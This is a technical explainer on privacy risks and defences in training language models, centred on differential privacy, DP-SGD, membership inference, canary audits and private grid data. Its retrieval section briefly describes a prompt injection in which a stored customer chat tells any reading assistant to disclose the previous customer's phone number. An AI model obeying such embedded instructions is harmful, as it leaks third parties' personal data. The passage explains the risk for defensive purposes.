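*SMI* (2026) argues that membership inference is structurally unsuited to auditing unlearning, although it appears to need less compute than other audits. One reason is that gradient ascent can leave a record with an abnormally high loss. An attack that treats low loss as the sign of membership would then classify the record as absent, even though the abnormal loss is itself a trace of the record.

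Attempts to recover unlearned data can also wrongly suggest that the model still contains it. *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, by Feng, Xu and colleagues, points out that some tests add substantial new information to the model, so what they recover may not have been there before. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) addresses this by giving the same further training to a model that never had the data, and counts only faster recovery in the unlearned model as evidence that some of the data remained. The objection does not apply to Hu and colleagues' main result, because they read the model's probabilities without training it further.

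### Keeping the records in a database

An organisation can avoid most of these difficulties by not training on the records. In retrieval-augmented generation, the records stay in a database. When an employee asks a question, software searches the database and adds relevant passages to the prompt, and the model answers from them. The search should cover only records that the employee may read. If the software instead adds restricted passages to the prompt and instructs the model not to reveal them, a cleverly worded question may still extract them.

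Keeping records in a searchable database instead of training the model on them prevents leaks from the model's weights. A stolen copy of the model contains nothing from the archive, and an engineer who deletes a ticket from the database and its search index removes it from all future answers. However, retrieval does not teach the model the organisation's style or the patterns across thousands of records. A company that needs those can fine-tune the model on a small, carefully cleaned set of records and retrieve the facts from the database.

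Retrieval also creates its own leaks. Because the model handles exact text, one mistake in the access rules can expose a whole record word for word. If an outside provider runs the model, every prompt also sends that provider the retrieved records. Users can easily establish membership if they are able to ask whether the archive holds anything about a named person. Records can also contain instructions. A customer might write in a chat that any assistant reading it should add the previous customer's phone number to its reply, and a model that treats the retrieved chat as a command may disclose the number.

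Access rules apply to documents, but a model can draw conclusions that no single document contains. Suppose a contractor for a grid operator may read the maintenance calendar, the load reports and a list of customers with priority supply. The calendar shows that substation A will be out of service on 14 May. The load reports show that substation B carries A's load whenever A is off, and the customer list shows that the regional hospital depends on those two substations. Together, these documents reveal that on 14 May a single fault at B would cut off the hospital. The contractor could have worked this out, given a few hours and a reason to look, but a model can do it in answer to one question about risks in May.

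The operator can restrict which collections a single question may search together, or have someone review questions that span several collections. Both measures work only for combinations that someone anticipated, and they also block engineers who need the combined information to keep a hospital supplied.

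## Differential privacy: the guarantee and the training method

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can change the outcome of training, whatever the record contains. Unlike cleaning software and access rules, it does not require anyone to decide in advance which details are sensitive. If the electricity supplier trained its chatbot this way with a strict enough limit, training would be almost equally likely to produce the same model with or without the customer's chat about chemotherapy.

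### The definition

A differentially private training procedure uses chance deliberately, so the same records can produce many different models, some more probable than others. Call the procedure M. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

for every set S of possible results and every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′. Two datasets are neighbours if they are identical except that one contains an extra record. For the supplier, D might be the archive with the customer's chat and D′ the archive without it. The inequality must also hold with the two swapped. S is any group of results that someone might care about, such as all the models that complete "Her account number is" correctly.

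Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 7.4 when ε is 2, and 2,981 when ε is 8. If ε and δ were both zero, no record could affect the model, so the model could not learn anything from the data.

Suppose the customer's account number is nine random digits that appear in no other record, and an attacker gets 1,000 guesses. If the model never trained on her chat, the chance that one of the guesses is right is one in a million. Training on the chat can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a million if ε is 2, or about 0.3% if ε is 8, ignoring δ. Even a large ε can therefore protect a random secret from extraction.

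The allowance δ needs to be very small. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), issued by the US standards agency NIST, describes a procedure that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's whole record. This procedure can satisfy the definition with a δ of 1/n. With 5,000 chats, a δ of 1 in 5,000 would permit the full exposure of one customer, so developers choose a value well below 1/n.

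Some developers define neighbours as datasets that differ by the replacement of one record. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so an ε of 2 for adding or removing a record becomes 4 for replacing one. Anyone comparing the ε values of two products needs to know which definition each developer used.

The guarantee also covers anything people later make from the model without using the records again. If the supplier generates 100,000 artificial chats with a differentially private model, the file has the same ε and δ as the model, and so does a file of a million. Unlike output filters, the guarantee still holds if an outsider gets a copy of the weights.

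### What a membership attacker can achieve

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let S be the set of all models that would make a particular attacker conclude that the customer's chat was in the training data. If the chat was in the data, the probability of getting a model in S is the attack's true positive rate. If it was not, that probability is the false positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives

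true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

as *That which we call private* (2019) sets out. No property of the attack enters the argument, so the limit applies equally to LiRA and to attacks that nobody has invented yet. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, also proved the converse: a procedure that limits both kinds of error in this way, for every test and every pair of neighbours, is differentially private.

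The second kind of error is a missed training record. Swapping D and D′ gives

true positive rate ≤ 1 − (1 − δ − false positive rate) / e^ε

This second inequality matters at high false positive rates. If δ is negligible, the two limits form two straight lines on a graph of true against false positive rates. They meet where the false positive rate is 1/(1 + e^ε), and the area under them is the highest AUC that any attack can reach:

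highest AUC = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The next table shows the limits for three values of ε. The last column applies to someone who already thought it 30% likely that a person's record was in the data, such as the employer who saw a worker enter a clinic.

| ε | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives | Highest AUC | Highest belief after the attack, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.525 | 32% |
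| 2 | 7.4% | 0.88 | 76% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.9997 | 99.9% |

At an ε of 8, the first inequality gives a limit of 2,981%, which rules nothing out because it is above 100%, so the 99.97% limit comes from the second.

The last column follows from a result in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025). When δ is zero, the attack can multiply the odds of membership by at most e^ε. If ε is 2, odds of 3 to 7 can therefore rise to at most about 22 to 7, and a one-in-1,000 chance that a random person is in the data can rise to at most about 0.7%.

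Near and Darais describe an ε of 1 or less as a conservative choice that gives strong protection in most cases. Many organisations have used values between 1 and 20, and experiments suggest that those at the upper end don't always give meaningful protection.

The limits assume an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset and every detail of the training method except the random draws. Real attackers usually know much less. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) considers an attacker who holds a pool of candidate records, half of which were used in training. Some procedures limit this attacker to a success rate of two thirds even though they are not differentially private at any finite ε. A realistic attack may therefore fail even when ε is so large that the formal guarantee is weak.

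### Training with DP-SGD

An organisation could train a model normally and add noise to the finished weights. But nobody can calculate tightly how much one record affects those weights, so the noise would have to cover the worst case, and it would ruin the model. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, instead limited each record's effect at every step of training. Their method is DP-SGD, or differentially private stochastic gradient descent, and each step goes as follows:

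1. The software builds a batch by including each record independently with a fixed probability q, such as 1%.
2. It computes the gradient of each record in the batch separately.
3. It clips each gradient. Any gradient longer than a chosen length C shrinks to length C, and the others stay as they are.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to every entry of the total and divides by the expected batch size. The noise comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier.
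5. It updates the weights with the result, as in ordinary training.

A separate program, the accountant, works out the ε and δ of the whole run from q, σ and the number of steps.

The clipping formula for a gradient g with length ‖g‖ is

clipped g = g × min(1, C / ‖g‖)

As an example, suppose a model has two weights and is trained with a clipping length C of 1 and a noise multiplier of 1. The batch contains the customer's chat, which has a long gradient because it is unusual, and a routine chat about a meter reading.

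| Stage | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the customer's chat (length 5) | 3 | 4 |
| After clipping (length 1) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Gradient of the routine chat (length 0.5, unchanged) | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Total of the clipped gradients | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Random noise | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Noisy total | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Divided by the expected batch size of 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

With a step size of 0.1, the two weights fall by 0.02 and 0.06. Ordinary training would have used the average of the original gradients, (1.65, 1.8), almost all of which comes from the customer's chat.

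Without her chat, the total before noise would have been (0.3, −0.4). The noisy total of (0.4, 1.2) is therefore about 2.3 times as likely with her chat as without it. Someone who saw the noisy total and knew the other chat could suspect that hers was included, but not be sure.

Many ordinary training runs also clip gradients, but only to keep training stable, and they can clip the batch average. This doesn't protect individual records, because one large gradient can still determine the direction of the average. DP-SGD therefore has to clip each record's gradient before averaging. Computing these separate gradients is the slowest part of the method, according to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023).

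The model can still learn because common patterns add up while the noise in the total stays the same size. If 1,000 chats each push a weight by 0.5 in the same direction, the total is 500 and the noise is typically about 1. A single chat contributes at most 1. Larger batches and archives therefore make private training easier.

DP-SGD is harder with more weights because it adds separate noise to each one. For p trained weights, the noise vector has a typical length of σ × C × √p. When σ is 1, that is about 4,096 times the clipping length for the full matrix of 16.8 million weights in the earlier LoRA example, and 256 times for the adapter's 65,536 weights. This is one reason developers often combine DP-SGD with LoRA.

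The clipping length does not affect ε, because the noise grows in proportion to it, but it does affect how well the model learns. Clipping discards most of the information in large gradients if the length is too short, and training adds more noise than necessary if it is too long.

### Accounting across steps

Each step reveals a little more about the customer's chat. In the simplest accounting, the ε and δ of every step add up, so 100 analyses with an ε of 0.1 each have a total ε of 10. A better theorem in Kairouz and colleagues' paper accounts for the leaks partly canceling out, because the noise sometimes points away from the truth. For the same 100 analyses, it gives a total ε of about 5.9, with an extra δ of 0.00001.

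DP-SGD runs for thousands of steps, so even this better theorem gives totals too large to be useful. Abadi and colleagues calculated a tighter bound on the total by using the exact distribution of the noise and the random choice of batches. In their example, each batch contained about 1% of the data, σ was 4 and training ran for 10,000 steps. For the same training run with δ at 0.00001, the older theorem gave an ε of 9.34 and their method gave 1.26.

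Random batches help protect the customer's chat because an attacker does not know which steps used it. With q at 1%, about 99 steps in 100 contain no information about it. If every step used her chat and σ was 1, an attacker who saw all the noisy totals and accepted a false positive rate of 1% could achieve a true positive rate of 9% after one step, 37% after four and almost 100% after 100.

Developers usually choose ε, δ and the number of steps, then use the accountant to find the smallest σ that meets the target. In *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) trained a language model on about 7,000 problems with an ε of 8 and about 128 problems in each batch. They needed a σ of 0.484 for 50 steps and 0.520 for 100.

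The final (ε, δ) pair omits much of what the privacy accountant computes. One training run satisfies many pairs, with a larger ε for each smaller δ. Near and Darais give an example in which an ε of 1.45 with a δ of 0.01 and an ε of 4.39 with a δ of 10⁻²⁰ describe the same guarantee. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) write in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* that a realistic procedure with an ε of 8 at a δ of 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with an ε of 6 at a δ of 10⁻⁵.

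They also show how much the pair can exaggerate the danger. For one published DP-SGD run, the pair alone permits a true positive rate of 99.95% at a false positive rate of 10%. The exact calculation permits only 61%. They recommend reporting a single number, μ, which describes how well an attacker could tell apart two bell curves of width 1 whose centres lie μ apart. The highest true positive rate is then

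Φ(μ − z)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and z is the point with a share equal to the false positive rate above it. For a false positive rate of 1%, z is 2.33. A μ of about 1.56 reproduces the 61%, and it gives a limit of 22% at 1% false positives, where the pair gives no useful limit. This format suits many DP-SGD runs but not every private method, so developers need to check the fit before they publish μ alone.

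### The unit of privacy

The two neighbouring datasets differ by one record, and the developer decides what counts as a record. Near and Darais consider this choice, called the unit of privacy, in many ways more important than ε. If the unit is a single smart-meter reading, the guarantee hides whether the meter recorded 0.4 or 3 kilowatt-hours at a particular time, but not the household's habits, which show up in thousands of readings. Likewise, protecting each taxi trip separately does not hide the home address that a passenger returns to every night.

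For language models, the unit is often one sequence, a stretch of text of fixed length. Suppose the supplier trains with an ε of 2 and a δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sequence, and a customer who writes often fills five sequences. Removing all her data means taking five steps from one dataset to a neighbour, and the factor e^ε applies at each step. This rule is group privacy. For k records,

ε for the group = k × ε

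δ for the group = k × e^((k − 1) × ε) × δ

| Sequences from one customer | ε | δ | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 55% |
| 3 | 6 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 99.8% |
| 5 | 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | over 99.99% |

A more careful sum lowers the last δ to about 3.8 × 10⁻⁷, but ε is still 10. A guarantee that looks strong for one sequence therefore provides almost no guaranteed protection for a customer who wrote five.

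The pair overstates the risk here too. If the run had the bell-curve form that Gomez and colleagues describe, the pair for one sequence would correspond to a μ of about 0.33. Five sequences can shift the total five times as far, which would raise μ to about 1.66 and the limit on the true positive rate at 1% false positives to about 25%, still more than ten times the 2.3% for one sequence. Checking whether a given run has this form requires knowing q, σ and the number of steps.

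It is better to make the customer the unit of protection from the start. The supplier can keep at most a fixed number of chats from each customer, or combine everything from one customer into a single gradient and clip that. Both approaches reduce accuracy because there are fewer customers than chats and each contributes more data, which makes any one customer harder to hide. The first also discards data. If the limit resets every day, it protects a customer's activity on a single day but not a pattern that repeats daily.

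Free text, unlike tables of readings, can put one person's secret in another person's record. If a patient's message describes her brother's addiction, a guarantee for each patient protects what she contributed but not what his other relatives wrote about him. Near and Darais warn that in free text it is often unclear whose data is whose.

### What the guarantee leaves out

If a router password appears in 300 nightly backups, its ε is 300 times that of a single backup. With an ε of 2 per backup, the total is 600, which gives no meaningful protection. Deduplication and pattern matching remain useful because they remove the repeated strings that differential privacy cannot hide.

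Record-level differential privacy also doesn't protect an organisation's aggregate secrets, such as its network's address scheme or a discount that agents offer in hundreds of chats, because they don't depend on any one record. A group of utilities training a model together could protect such secrets by making each utility's whole dataset the unit of privacy, as some forms of private federated training do. A utility training alone can't do this, because removing that unit would leave no data.

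The guarantee covers only the records that went through private training. If the supplier fine-tunes a base model with DP-SGD, the guarantee limits what the adapter reveals about the chats, but not what the base model had already memorised from the web, which might include the customer's post in a public help forum. An earlier adapter trained on the same chats without noise remains just as dangerous. Developers also often run several trials to choose the step size and other settings. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their ε covers the reported run but not the earlier trials.

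DP-SGD also requires trust in whoever runs the training, because the software processes the original records. It doesn't prevent someone from stealing those records or an engineer from reading them. In local differential privacy, each person adds noise to their own data before sending it, but this takes so much noise in total that developers rarely use it for complex models.

The privacy proof for DP-SGD may not hold for the software that implements it. The proof assumes that each record enters each batch independently. Abadi and colleagues noted that practical implementations instead shuffle the records and cut them into batches, so the ε that the accountant calculates may not apply to the run. Zhao and colleagues describe other risks. If the software rescales gradients using a batch average before clipping, one record can alter the contributions of others. If a recovery file containing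 the random-number generator's state leaks, an attacker can reproduce the noise and subtract it. Computers also store numbers with limited precision, so the noise never exactly follows the Gaussian distribution that the proof assumes.

NIST's draft strongly recommends well-tested libraries over custom code. One option is JAX Privacy, an open-source library that Google used to train its language model VaultGemma (Sinha, McKenna et al., 2026, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*). An organisation can also look for mistakes by attacking its own model with canaries. If the stated ε is 2, an attack with a false positive rate of 1% should find at most 7.4% of the canaries. If it reliably finds 20%, there is a mistake in the code or the accounting. A rate below the limit would not prove the code correct.

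## Differential privacy in practice: protection and cost

Few organisations have trained a language model with DP-SGD from the first step, because the noise makes the model worse and the large batches make training expensive. Google published the weights of one such model, VaultGemma, in 2025. It has one billion parameters, and Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe it as the largest open-weight language model trained this way at the time. The guarantee is an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. It covers pre-training, so it extends to the web pages and code that an ordinary base model might have memorised.

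### A private model with a billion weights

Google used the same 13 trillion tokens as for its Gemma 2 models, which make about 12.7 billion sequences. Training took 100,000 steps, with an average of about 518,000 sequences per batch and a noise multiplier σ of 0.61. Each sequence therefore had about a 1 in 24,500 chance of being in a given batch, and was used in about four steps on average.

The privacy proof assumes random batches, but the software uses fixed-size ones, so the team also sampled each batch at random and then padded or cut it to size. The accounting method allows for the cuts, and padding took up less than 2% of each batch.

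The published settings allow a sharper estimate of the protection than the pair (ε, δ) does. For a long run with small random batches, a standard approximation is

μ ≈ q × √(T × (e^(1/σ²) − 1))

where q is the chance that a sequence enters a batch, T is the number of steps and μ measures how well an attacker could tell whether the sequence was used. Here μ comes to about 0.05. At a false positive rate of 1%, an attacker who saw every noisy step could then find about 1.1% of the training sequences, while the pair permits 7.4%. Google's sampling could put the same document into the data up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy separately. For a one-sequence document with seven copies, μ rises to about 0.33 and the limit to about 2.3%.

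These limits are much lower than the earlier figure of 25% for five sequences, which came from fitting a bell curve to the same (ε, δ) pair. The fit was poor because δ in this run depends on very rare, extreme draws of noise. The approximation is still an estimate, and Google guarantees only the (ε, δ) pair.

The team checked for memorisation by running the usual 50-token test on about a million training passages, also counting continuations that differed from the original by up to 10%. It found no matches, although every ordinary Gemma model it tested had produced some. Finding none in a million random passages means the true rate is probably below three in a million. That would still allow up to about 38,000 matches among 12.7 billion sequences, so the test supports the guarantee but could not replace it.

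The price is visible in standard tests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights, no privacy | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The gap to Gemma 3 is only partly due to privacy, because Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training recipe. The comparison with GPT-2 is more informative, because a private model from 2025 performed roughly like a non-private one from 2019. The largest relative loss was in recalling facts.

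### Why private models stay small

Google chose the model's size and batch size with the help of scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from quantities such as its size and the length of training. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, worked out such laws for private training. They start from the usual estimate of the computing a run needs:

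operations ≈ 6 × weights × sequences per batch × tokens per sequence × steps

Without privacy, many small batches work about as well as a few large ones, up to a point, but DP-SGD favours very large batches because they reduce the noise added to each update. This noise is proportional to σ/B, where σ is the noise multiplier and B is the batch size. Suppose a developer doubles the batch size and halves the number of steps, which takes the same amount of computing. Each record is now more likely to be in any given batch, so σ has to rise to keep the same privacy guarantee. It rises by less than a factor of two, so σ/B falls.

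To map the trade-off, McKenna and colleagues trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights at 18 noise levels. They kept the real batches at 1,024 sequences but added the noise of a much larger batch, so that they could predict the results of runs too large for them to carry out. This method assumes that batch size matters mainly through its effect on noise, and they expected it to understate the benefit of large batches somewhat.

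One study found that the best model for a given amount of computing is usually at least ten times smaller when trained with differential privacy than without it. Choosing the right combination of model size, batch size and number of training steps cut the computing needed for a similar result by a factor of 5 to 100.

VaultGemma shows how far the best combination can favor training tokens over model size. Its training processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or 53,000 for every weight. Developers of ordinary models often aim for about 20. At 20 tokens per weight, the same computing would train a model with about 51 billion weights. The team shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to fit more of them in each batch. Its version of the scaling law predicted the final loss to within 1%.

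More computing doesn't always help. When each batch already contains a large share of the data, the noise in the average gradient is approximately

C × √T / (μ × N)

where C is the clipping length and N is the number of records. The batch size has dropped out, so a bigger batch brings no further benefit. Only more records, a weaker guarantee or fewer steps will reduce the noise.

This is a problem for a company with a small archive. Suppose the electricity supplier trains on all 5,000 of its chats at each of 100 steps, with an ε of about 2 and a δ of 0.00001, which corresponds to a μ of 0.5. The noise on each weight is then 0.004 × C. Across the 65,536 weights of the earlier LoRA example, the noise has a typical length of 1.02 × C, while the average clipped gradient, which is all the chats contribute to a step, can't be longer than C. With 500,000 chats, the noise would be a hundred times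 smaller.

A model can still learn something from 5,000 chats, because noise from different steps partly cancels out while a consistent signal adds up. But the supplier would do better to collect more chats than to rent more processors.

### A benchmark that exceeds its own limit

Most organisations would start from a public base model and apply DP-SGD only during fine-tuning. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested how well this protects the fine-tuning data. Their main model was Pythia 1B, an open model with a public pre-training set. They fine-tuned it in four ways, including LoRA and full fine-tuning, with a privacy guarantee for each chunk of 256 tokens.

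The membership attack was RMIA, which compares a target model with reference models. In the strongest version, the single reference model was trained from the same base with the same method, but on a different part of the fine-tuning data. In a more realistic version, the attacker used only the public base model. The table gives the average AUC. The unfamiliar data were chat dialogues and German Wikipedia articles, and the familiar data were books, code and emails from the same sources as the pre-training set.

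| Fine-tuning data | Reference model | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | Trained on another part of the same data | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Unfamiliar | Public base model | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Familiar | Trained on another part of the same data | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Familiar | Public base model | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Marek and colleagues conclude that familiar data leak more and that practical protection needs an ε below 0.1. But a valid guarantee at ε = 0.1 limits AUC to about 0.525, or 0.55 if the test amounted to swapping one record for another. The reported averages of 0.61 and 0.64 exceed both limits, and full fine-tuning on code reached 0.80. The paper does not discuss this conflict.

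The reference model is one possible source of the excess. Suppose the target model learnt nothing and gives every chat a loss of 2.7. If the reference model was trained on the non-member chats, it might give them a loss of 2.3 and the members 2.7. Comparing the two models would then separate the groups perfectly, although the target revealed nothing. Marek and colleagues do not explain how they chose members and non-members, but they list knowing the exact data split as one of the attacker's advantages.

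This can't fully explain the AUC if the reference model also had an ε of 0.1. Swapping a member for a non-member would change two records in each model's training data, four in all, so the two models together could allow an AUC of at most about 0.60. A non-random split, a test record spread over several protected chunks, or a mistake in the private training could explain the rest.

The researchers chose the best attack settings after seeing the results, which also raises the measured success of the attack, though probably only slightly. With 1,000 records in each group and ten independent settings, picking the best would add about 0.02 to the score of an attack that guessed at random.

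Other results also suggest a problem with the test. On the chat dialogues, the base model had a loss of 2.75 on new examples and 2.76 after LoRA fine-tuning at an ε of 0.1, so it learnt little and should have leaked little about its training data. On books, full fine-tuning gave a slightly higher AUC at an ε of 0.1 than at 8, although the stronger privacy at 0.1 should have lowered it. The researchers tuned each run to reach a similar loss across methods, so the runs also differed in training length and step size.

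The figures therefore cannot show that a correct guarantee of ε = 0.1 leaks this much, or that familiar data are riskier under such a guarantee. The results with the base model as reference are easier to accept, and they suggest that private fine-tuning stops most of what an outsider could do with the public weights, even at ε = 8.

An ε of 0.1 would also be hard to use. Marek and colleagues scored the model's dialogue summaries from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with human-written ones. With LoRA, the score was 44.0 without differential privacy, 38.4 at an ε of 8 and 17.9 at an ε of 0.1.

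### Auditing with planted canaries

An organisation can test for such problems by auditing its own training. Rearranging the limit on an attack's true positive rate turns a successful attack into a lower bound on the real ε:

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)

Suppose the electricity supplier claims an ε of 2 for its chatbot. An engineer writes 2,000 random canaries and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to put it in the training data, so about 1,000 go in. After training, the engineer ranks all 2,000 by how much more probable they are under the chatbot than under the base model, guesses that the top 210 were in the training data, and is right about 200 of them.

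The true positive rate is 20% and the false positive rate is 1%, so ε is at least ln 20, or about 3.0. But the ten false alarms could easily have been fifteen by chance. With a cautious lower estimate of 17.9% for the true positive rate and a cautious upper estimate of 1.7% for the false positive rate, the bound falls to about 2.4. That is still above 2, so the supplier's claim is almost certainly wrong.

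The formula describes one record over many training runs, but the engineer tested many canaries in one run. Thomas Steinke, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski showed in 2023 how to make a single-run audit valid. If δ is negligible and the tosses were independent, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 88% when ε is 2. The engineer should then expect at most about 185 correct guesses out of 210. The probability of getting at least 200 by luck is below one in 1,000.

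A low audit result proves much less than a high one, partly because the number of canaries limits the lower bound on ε that an audit can establish. With 1,000 planted and 1,000 unplanted canaries, even a perfect attack would support a bound of only about 5.8, so the audit could not show that the true ε was as high as 8.

Canaries should also differ from one another. Marek and colleagues built each set of canaries from the same ten tokens and added them to 1% of the training examples. In full fine-tuning on familiar data, random canaries had an average exposure of 3.7 bits at an ε of 0.1 and 1.6 bits at an ε of 8, compared with 1.44 bits for an unmemorised canary. The shared tokens may partly explain this result, since a privacy guarantee for one chunk doesn't hide a pattern that occurs in many.

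### Private models and facts

Differential privacy may also make a model's statements less reliable. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI products and related topics and 231 on science, all too recent to be in the model's pre-training data.

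The researchers then gave the model a title and had it write the article. A second language model split the generated text into claims and checked them against the real article. The factual score is the percentage of claims the second model accepted.

| GPT-J model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
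| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

The differences from non-private training were modest, and the one at an ε of 16 on AI articles was not clearly significant. But non-private fine-tuning raised the score on the AI articles by only 4.8 points, and the model trained at an ε of 16 kept less than one point of that gain. At an ε of 8, the model scored slightly below the model before fine-tuning.

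Five computer science students checked some of the claims by hand. In the more accurate group of articles, they gave claims from the non-private model an average truth rating of 0.51 and claims from the private model 0.43. The share of claims that the source supported fell more, from 0.54 to 0.32. Perplexity, the usual measure of private training, would not have revealed these declines, since the private models often had lower (better) perplexity on the same topics.

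The private model's predictions were flatter, with probability spread over more tokens. Ramesh and colleagues measured this with the effective vocabulary, which is e raised to the entropy of the prediction. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the effective vocabulary is 1.4. With three tokens at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it is 2.8. Sampling from a flatter prediction is more likely to pick a wrong date or name.

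The noise also changed the order of the likely tokens on the new articles, where the model made more false statements. On articles from pre-training, private fine-tuning left both the order and the factual scores almost unchanged. Flatter token probabilities alone may therefore matter less than the failure to learn the new facts. A model that hasn't learnt a fact but has to write a full article will often invent one. The researchers did not test models trained to admit that they don't know.

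In a separate experiment, the small GPT-2 model was trained for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, the model learnt facts that appeared once per pass. At an ε of 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at 13 or below it learnt none of the facts even with 60. These thresholds depend on the tiny dataset of only 580 examples per pass, so they do not apply directly to a large archive.

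VaultGemma had a similar weakness. It scored 43.2 on the AI articles, compared with 49.4 for Gemma 2, a larger model trained without differential privacy on the same data mixture. It scored 39.5 on the science articles, about the same as GPT-2's 39.1, although GPT-2 was released before those articles existed.

A hospital that trained its model with differential privacy would still need a searchable database for facts that appear in only a few notes, such as a rare drug reaction.

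### Private data about a power grid

Choosing what to protect is difficult for a utility. It may want to share realistic loads with researchers without revealing how much electricity a particular factory uses. *Synthesizing Grid Data with Cyber Resilience and Privacy Guarantees* (Wu and Dvorkin, 2025) starts from a common method that adds noise directly to each load, without training a model. The privacy guarantee covers a change of up to α megawatts in one load, and the noise has scale α/ε.

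If α is 10 megawatts and the utility uses an ε of 0.5 for the loads, the noise changes each load by 20 megawatts on average. This makes it hard to tell a factory that uses 100 megawatts from one that uses 110, but anyone can still see that a 300-megawatt steelworks is large.

The real grid may be unable to supply the noisy loads, so a second step adjusts them until the grid could supply them at about the real cost. The utility also adds noise to the real cost, which uses another part of its privacy budget. The adjustment doesn't access the real loads again, so it uses no more of the budget.

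The privacy guarantee doesn't stop someone from using the file to plan an attack. An intruder who can falsify load measurements might make demand appear to move from one place to another without changing the total, misleading operators into overloading a line. Wu and Dvorkin found that an attack planned with the private loads still substantially raised the cost of running the real grid. Their remedy adds a penalty to the adjustment step for loads that would help plan such an attack. A larger penalty makes the grid safer but the data less realistic.

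This method protects loads, but a utility may worry more about the network. Campbell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) aim to protect both in *Differentially Private Synthetic Voltage Phasor Release for Distribution Grids*. They fit a private statistical model to customers' loads, draw artificial loads from it, and calculate the voltages these loads would cause on the real network. The utility then releases the voltages.

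Voltages depend on both the loads and the network. Because the loads are random, the observed voltages could have come from the real network or a slightly different one. Campbell and colleagues prove that this randomness can give a differential privacy guarantee for the network without added noise, so the voltages still obey the physics of the real grid.

Here neighbouring datasets differ by a small change in the network rather than by one record. A single utility can therefore protect some of its network structure, which record-level training cannot do. The guarantee covers only changes up to a chosen size, which can include switching a line if the limit is large enough, so it doesn't hide the network as a whole.

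The guarantee for the network also weakens with each new set of voltages the utility releases, because each set comes from the real network and an analyst with many sets could average out the randomness. The utility would therefore have to set a total privacy budget for the network before the first release. It can draw unlimited artificial loads, because drawing them does not use the customers' records again.

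### Noise in the answers

Adding noise to a model's answers avoids the drawbacks of noisy training. One method uses PAC ("probably approximately correct") privacy, which the computer scientists Hanshen Xiao and Srinivas Devadas proposed in 2023. PAC privacy limits how much an attacker's chance of guessing a secret can improve.

For PAC-private generation, the electricity supplier could train many versions of its chatbot without noise, each on a random half of the chats, and secretly pick one to answer customers. The secret is which chats that version trained on. Before releasing a number, such as the probability of the next token, the software measures how much it varies between versions and adds noise to match:

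information revealed ≤ ½ × ln(1 + variance between versions / variance of the noise)

If the supplier allows 0.0001 units of information per number, the noise must be about 71 times as large as the standard deviation between versions. For an ordinary word whose probability has a standard deviation of 0.0002 between versions, the noise is about 0.014, which is too little to obscure the word. If half the versions give a digit of a customer's account number a probability of 0.4 and the others give it almost zero, the noise is about 14 and hides the digit completely.

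Each number the model releases can add to what an attacker learns about the training data. An attacker who starts with a 50% chance of guessing whether a chat was in the data can reach at most 57% after 100 numbers and 72% after 1,000. After about 7,000, the guarantee no longer limits the attacker. Counting one number per token is optimistic, since a model chooses each token from tens of thousands of possibilities. A public chatbot could use up its privacy budget in a day.

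These sums hold for questions fixed in advance. If attackers choose each question after seeing the previous answer, the software must recalculate the noise based on what they may already have learnt.

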